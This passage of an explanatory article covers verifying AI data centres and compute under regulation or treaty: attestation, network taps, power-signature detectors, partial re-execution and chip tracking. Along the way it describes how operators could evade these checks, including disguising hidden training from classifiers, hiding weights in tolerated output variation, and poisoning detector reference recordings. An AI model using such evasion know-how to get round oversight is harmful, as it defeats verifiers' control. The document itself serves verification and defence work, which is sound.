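If getting caught would cost a cloud company $10 billion and the chance of getting caught were 20%, the company would have no reason to steal anything worth less than $2 billion. The hospitals' records are worth far less than that, but the weights of a leading AI model might not be, especially if the buyer were a state.

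Secrecy weakens the deterrent further. If the chance of discovery fell to 1%, the same $10 billion loss would deter only thefts worth less than $100 million. Governments can impose this kind of secrecy, and an operator under a secret order is not weighing profit against reputation. The Ritual post counts over 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Demanding records is very different from ordering an operator to tamper with a server, and the post calls its most extreme scenario, in which chip makers hand over their keys, speculative.

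The premise also fails for an employee acting alone, who could take a bribe while the company bore most of the loss. It is weak for a small hosting company that few people have heard of, and nearly worthless for a front company. An operator whose own training runs are under investigation is not a disinterested third party.

Running the same job with several operators helps protect the accuracy of the result but makes it harder to keep the data confidential. Suppose each of three operators has an independent 5% chance of cheating. If the customer compares their results, a false result goes unnoticed only if all three cheat in the same way, and the chance of that is at most 0.0125%. But if all three hold the same secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it rises to about 14%.

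Another option is to have outsiders confirm that a server is where its operator claims. An alliance of blockchain companies, also called Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to do this. Its first verification ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, according to zkVerify (2025), a member. This reduces reliance on the operator's word, but at five machines per ceremony, a site with 12,500 servers would need 2,500 ceremonies.

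### From one server to a whole data center

DCEA's prototype covers a server's CPU, whereas AI governance mostly concerns GPUs. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU, so the TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack breaks GPU attestation too. If the virtual machine checked its GPUs and included their IDs in its own report, a verifier could also use evidence of the CPU's location to locate the GPUs attached to it.

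AMD's version of confidential computing lacks the runtime measurements that DCEA compares. Arm's version does have them, and Rezabek and colleagues expect the protocol to work there without changes to its logic, but they knew of no commercially available hardware to test it on. This gap matters because Nvidia's newest racks use Arm-based CPUs.

A verifier would also have to combine a lot of evidence. At a site with 12,500 servers, each server has CPUs, network cards and a TPM as well as GPUs. A draft profile for Intel hardware, published through the IETF (2024), describes how to combine evidence from several components into one report. Collecting the reports is quick because the servers can all respond at once, but investigating mismatches would take more work. Rezabek and colleagues warn that startup measurements differ between platforms for harmless reasons, and that someone may have to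 reconstruct the sequence of events to explain a difference. If 0.1% of the servers failed a daily check for such reasons, staff would have 12 or 13 cases to investigate every day.

Richardson (2025), in *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, points out that a device may be unable to detect where in a cabinet it is or which electrical circuit supplies it. This information has to come from outside the device, and human auditors may need to inspect the device to get it.

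Onni Aarne's 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining these kinds of evidence. Attestation already exists for CPUs, GPUs and network chips, but only piecemeal. Aarne would extend it across the data center, add tamper-evident cameras, and let third parties verify the access controls. An operator could then make claims about a model's general architecture, or the safeguards around it, without revealing the weights.

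The combination is valuable because cameras and attestation miss different things. The table shows what each would probably record.

| Event | Attestation | Cameras and access logs |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a failed GPU | A new GPU ID | A visit to that rack |
| Someone installs an altered hypervisor remotely | Changed measurements, if the launch is measured | Nothing |
| Someone tampers with a running server | Possibly nothing | A person opening the server |
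| Someone moves a server to another building without resetting it | A restart, then normal reports | The server leaving |

A new GPU ID with no recorded visit would be suspicious, and so would a visit to a rack where nothing needed repair. To make these comparisons, the verifier needs accurate clocks, a map of which server is in which rack, and unedited footage. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) notes that inspectors would have to check the cameras on site and that a sophisticated attacker might still get around them.

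Aarne thinks the proposal needs both technical development and precise standards, because governments cannot mandate or negotiate over something nobody has specified. Ruiloba Portilla's survey, which Aarne supervised, reviews existing security standards as groundwork for minimum requirements. The IETF drafts are narrower, with a POE covering one server, the Intel profile covering a platform's components, and Richardson's draft covering a device's position. A standard for a whole data center would also have to define how often each server must report, how long a gap in reporting is allowed, who maintains the rack map, and how many unexplained mismatches a site can have before it fails.

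## Verifying a data center when its operator may cheat

When an AI developer trains models in its own data center, the company under investigation has custody of the chips and employs the guards, which makes it easier to cheat. The same problem arises under a treaty when one state has to convince another that its data centers respect agreed limits.

Cheating would be harder for a company than for a state. A large developer has billions of dollars, but its employees can resign, talk to reporters or testify in court. It usually buys its chips from another company (Google, with its TPUs, is an exception), so it has little influence over their design. Ansari expects companies that cheat to rely mostly on weaknesses in software and firmware, which existing security features can address in principle. A state can classify the whole project, prosecute anyone who reveals it and order domestic chip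 makers to help. It may also have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits. Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of chips one at a time, and considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious danger because it could affect a whole production run.

Under a treaty, the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the developer could all be working for the same government, so a verifier may not be able to make the usual computer security assumption that someone in the supply chain is trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts to examine what a verifier could still establish.

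### What the verifier has to establish

In their framework, the operator first declares, confidentially, which chips it has and what it used them for. The verifier then needs to confirm four things:

- The operator really ran the jobs it declared, and they produced the declared results.
- Those jobs followed the rules. For example, a model passed a required safety test before release.
- The declared jobs account for nearly all the computing at known sites.
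- The operator has no large hidden sites.

A sensible cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to get around. Suppose the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a 90% chance of catching a secret job at a known site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A state that can afford to build a hidden site faces only a 20% chance of getting caught, however good the other checks are.

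Baker and colleagues limit their framework to jobs that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. Measurement error could hide smaller jobs, and looking for them would intrude on many harmless users.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four points by itself, so using several would provide backup.

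The most detailed evidence would come from security features in the AI chips. Special system software, protected by secure boot, would record each job and sign a certificate describing it. The chip would also keep a count of its certificates in memory that the owner cannot alter, so the operator could not delete one unnoticed. But the operator may be able to defeat the chip's security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Software updates cannot fix some hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

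Another layer uses network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data moving between chips or servers. The verifier checks whether this traffic fits the declared job. Taps between servers are fairly practical, but tapping every chip would mean redesigning proprietary links such as NVLink. Storing all the data from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps have to sample the data or analyze it immediately. If the chips encrypt their traffic, as they do in Nvidia's newer confidential modes, the operator also has to share the keys. Baker and colleagues say that no one has solved the main analytical task, which is to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

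The remaining technical layer uses analog sensors outside the chip, which measure its power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Sensors can show that a chip is busy but not whether a declared result is genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore combine them with partial re-execution, in which the verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of a declared job and compares the results.

| Technical layer | Use with existing chips | Use with chips from an untrusted maker |
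|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Only if the chips already have suitable security hardware | Only if outsiders can check both the design and the finished chips |
| Network taps | Practical between servers, very difficult between chips | Yes, if the verifier trusts the taps |
| Sensors with partial re-execution | Yes | Yes, though the verifier needs trustworthy chips for the re-execution |

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, a whistleblower would not stand out. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. These methods need little new technology and could start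 soon, but a state might use only a small, loyal team to carry out a violation. Such teams will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The technical layers are not fully independent. Network taps and sensors both require someone to search the building for unmonitored cables, and both send their data to a secure place for analysis. A failure in the search or at the secure place could undermine both layers at once. Reports of violations from employees don't depend on any of this equipment, so they are valuable even if they are unreliable by themselves.

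### Checking what a job really was

A verifier can check a claim about a particular job in at least four ways.

| Method | How it works | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audited logs | The hardware signs a record of the code and data it loaded, and an auditor examines them | The auditor misunderstands disguised code or data |
| Automatic classification | Software identifies the kind of job from its power use, traffic or other measurements | A forbidden job resembles a permitted one, or an unusual honest job looks suspicious |
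| Declared compute graph | The operator supplies a map of the job's calculations and the data passing between them, and the verifier compares it with the measured activity | Permitted and forbidden jobs can have the same graph |
| Restricted software framework | The operator builds every job from approved components | Honest new methods need exceptions, which also give cheats more room |

A compute graph shows how a model is trained but not what it learns. Training on novels could produce the same graph as training on virus genomes, so the verifier would still have to examine the data. A restricted framework makes the code easier to examine. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring separate functions for making a prediction, calculating the correction and updating the model. The verifier would supply the program that connects them, making it harder for an operator to load a finished model and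 pretend to have trained it.

Automatic classification is the cheapest of the four and has the most test results. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when users cooperated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarizes two newer studies that also tested classifiers against attempts to hide training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate on unfamiliar families of models, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Both did well against most disguises, but against some they had not learned, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's. An additional test restored Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to at least 98%. Classification therefore works well against disguises the verifier has anticipated, but a state would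 look for others.

Partial re-execution gives stronger evidence about a training run. The operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The verifier picks random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks that it arrives at the later checkpoint. This shows that the declared program can produce the declared result. The verifier also has to rule out records that the operator forged without doing the training. Making the model's starting values and the order of the training data verifiably random prevents several known kinds of forgery. However, researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

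### Why honest results vary

Two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different answers because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs split a calculation among thousands of small processors and may combine the results in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change which word a model chooses next.

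The verifier therefore has to accept small differences or it will accuse honest operators. But this tolerance gives a dishonest operator room to hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per word fragment could get past a good replay check. For a site where 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 fragments a second, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

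At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer.

The best remedy is to eliminate the variation. If the operator records the random numbers, the software version and how it grouped users' requests, the verifier can often reproduce a trained model's answers exactly on the same kind of hardware. In April 2026, DeepSeek released software that does this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Developers can also train models on fully repeatable equipment, as Google did for its first Gemini models. It is harder to reproduce results exactly on a different make of chip, which matters when the verifier does not trust the make the operator uses.

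### Accounting for the whole site

An operator could declare one job truthfully and run another in secret. To detect this, the verifier compares the total computing at the site with the amount that the declared jobs needed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes that cloud companies report each customer's use twice a year, gives the basic formula:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

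Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and they run for 90 days at 40% utilization:

10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

A 5% error in this total is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. An operator could therefore hide the training of a model that exceeds the 10^25 threshold for extra obligations under the EU AI Act. To prevent this, the verifier would need to keep the error below about 3.2% at this site, or 0.32% at a site with a million chips.

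More sensors would reduce independent errors but not errors shared by every chip. If each of the 100,000 chips had a sensor with an independent 5% error, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the total wrong by only about 0.016%. A mistaken assumption about utilization, however, shifts the estimate for every chip in the same direction. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. In this example, mistaking 42% for 40% would cause a 5% error.

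Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting.

The verifier can count how long the chips were active and assume that the declared jobs used them about as efficiently as possible. This catches an operator that pretends its software is slow to free chips for a secret job, but it also makes honest operators look suspicious if their software really is slow. If the verifier assumed 40% utilization and an honest operator achieved only 35%, about 3.9 × 10^25 operations would seem to be missing. The verifier could help the operator improve its software, but a state may not want to make a rival's data centers more efficient.

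The number of operations is hard to estimate from power use because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the cooling. Weather can matter too; for example, the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also repeats some calculations to avoid storing their results, so the chips may perform more operations than the declared job requires.

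The verifier can record the electrical signature of each permitted job, meaning the pattern of current or power it produces, then look for anything different. Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200 with a sensor clamped to its power supply, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from permitted work, so it did not need examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

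These are very good results, but they come from a single GPU running a small model, and the test did not include an operator who adapted the disguise to the detector. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, though the test's one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. A verifier could reduce the number by responding only when many GPUs trigger at once, since a large secret run would need thousands of them.

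The reference recordings are a more serious weakness because the verifier has to make them on the operator's chips. Leaving a permitted job out of the recordings usually caused constant alarms, which would alert the verifier to the mistake. But if training took place during the recording, the detector could learn to accept it and later miss hidden training. Training that made up about 5% of one part of the reference was enough to cause this. A verifier would therefore need strong control over the machine while making the recordings.

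No accounting method will explain every operation, so the parties need to agree on what happens when the totals don't match. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the discrepancy, then imposing more intrusive checks, and finally demanding a temporary pause or applying a partial penalty. Without such an agreement, one state could treat a 4% gap as a violation while the other considers it a measurement error.

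### Flaws inserted before delivery

Someone who changes a chip during design or manufacture could make it sign false reports or, on command, ignore a limit. Cankaya and colleagues note that a later update can't repair such a flaw. The verifier can look for flaws by taking sample chips apart and photographing each layer, of which a modern chip can have up to 100, with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip.

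Sampling works differently for these flaws than for tampering inside a data center. If every chip in a batch has the same flaw, the first chip inspectors open will contain it, but they may not recognize it. If only 10 chips in 100,000 have it, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including one. The verifier also has to examine the original design, because a chip can match its design and still contain a hidden function that the designer put there. Examining the design would require the chip maker to disclose some of its most valuable secrets.

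The parties would also have to revoke an untrusted chip maker's firmware-signing key and give someone else the authority to sign firmware. Employees might expose sabotage. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design usually requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, but a government that controls the company could restrict who sees it.

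Verifiers can avoid much of this problem by not relying on the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a monitoring device does not have to be as fast as an AI chip. Rival states could therefore make it together in an older type of factory, where each could watch the process.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for a data center's outside connections that needs no processor trusted by both sides. The verifier's equipment calculates hashes of the traffic. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose them.

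The gateway still needs testing in hardware. In the designers' simulation it handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. The designers do cite similar devices that have reached that speed. The gateway also only makes it harder to get the results of a secret job out of the building. A state that used a secret model entirely inside the site would not need to send much out, so the verifier would still have to account for the chips.

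### A shared place to examine secrets

To repeat part of a job, a verifier needs the model weights, the training code and sometimes users' messages. No company or state would willingly give these to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The operator guards the room around them and controls everything that leaves it.

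Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data center that the parties build and secure together. A check there would work roughly as follows:

1. While a job runs, the chips or network devices send the verifier hashes of its code and data.
2. The verifier later selects some of the hashes.
3. The operator brings the matching data to the neutral site, where the computers hash it again to confirm that nobody has changed it.
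4. The computers repeat that part of the job and run the agreed tests.
5. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the site.

The neutral site could be fairly small. Repeating 0.1% of the work of 100,000 chips over the same period would take about 100 chips of the same kind. But if the verifier suspects that those chips contain hidden flaws, it cannot rely on them to check the work. Imitating them in software on trusted hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, so the site would need about a million chips instead of 100. A more practical option is to convert the operator's program to run on trusted chips and accept approximate agreement, but this brings back the problem of varying results.

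Short answers reveal very little about a model. Ten thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1.25 kilobytes of information, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A single answer could still be sensitive, for example if it revealed that an army was training a model on a certain kind of data. The operator will therefore want to know the questions in advance, but the verifier will want to keep some secret so that the operator can't prepare for them.

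Users also have reason to worry, because these checks require someone to keep their messages. Storing the messages costs roughly 0.01% as much as processing them, but some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small customers. An exemption would require identity checks, since one large user could otherwise pose as thousands of small ones.

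Confidential computing could do some of this work without a neutral building. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the confidentiality it provides is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities. The pilot is therefore a good model for companies and regulators that cooperate, but a weaker one for rival states.

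### Looking for hidden data centers

A verifier could account for everything at every known site and still miss a hidden one. The best way to find hidden sites is to track chips from the factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a verifier could count most of them there. It could then check a random sample of owners until the chips are retired.

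This would be much harder for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China. Under the assumptions above, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, about 130 times the 5% accounting error. They are probably scattered among many owners, and some will have failed, but the comparison suggests that missing chips could matter far more than imprecise sensors.

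Analysts can search satellite images for construction, power equipment and heat. Baker and colleagues treat these images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building. Such a site would still need builders, technicians and suppliers of electrical equipment, any of whom might reveal it. At declared sites, inspectors could examine the building during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

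A state might also spread one training run across many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. DeepSeek's V3 is about 67 times as large as the largest of these. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that distributed training will become nearly as efficient as training in one place, and conclude that a robust agreement would have to cover small data centers too. Satellites would not help much in finding these sites, but tracking the chips would still work.

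### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by their readiness in April 2026. Several appear at more than one level because a simple version is much easier to build than one that can withstand a state. The table gives the main examples.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls, legal reporting requirements |
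| Near term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by timed reply, attestation with commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Operation counting on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, networking limits built into chips |

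Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is broadly right, although two supporting points need updating. Relying on an older source, Ansari says that confidential computing does not support jobs on several GPUs, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems now protect 72 GPUs together. Ansari also says that nobody has systematically tested workload classification against evasion, but the 2026 studies that Kimpson describes have begun to do this. Neither development solves the harder problems of physical attacks and flaws inserted by the chip's maker.

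Harack and colleagues seem more optimistic. They find that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Much of the difference comes from what they would build. New features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread, while separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Ansari notes that CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If development began in April 2026, on-chip mechanisms would become common between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would leave the few that make them now with less power to require the mechanisms.

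A UN Scientific Advisory Board brief, which does not represent the UN's position, found no consensus among experts on whether hardware could verify an agreement between states. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility." Baker and colleagues take a position between these extremes. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect operators to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress.

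The optimistic forecasts deserve some weight because they rely mostly on familiar technology, such as sensors, network equipment and guarded buildings. But Kimpson's test covered only one GPU, and Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is still a design. The forecasts also assume a serious effort. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. Even under the most optimistic estimate in the UN brief, the work would require tens of millions. With only the funding Baker and colleagues describe, the Oxford report's five years would probably be too short.
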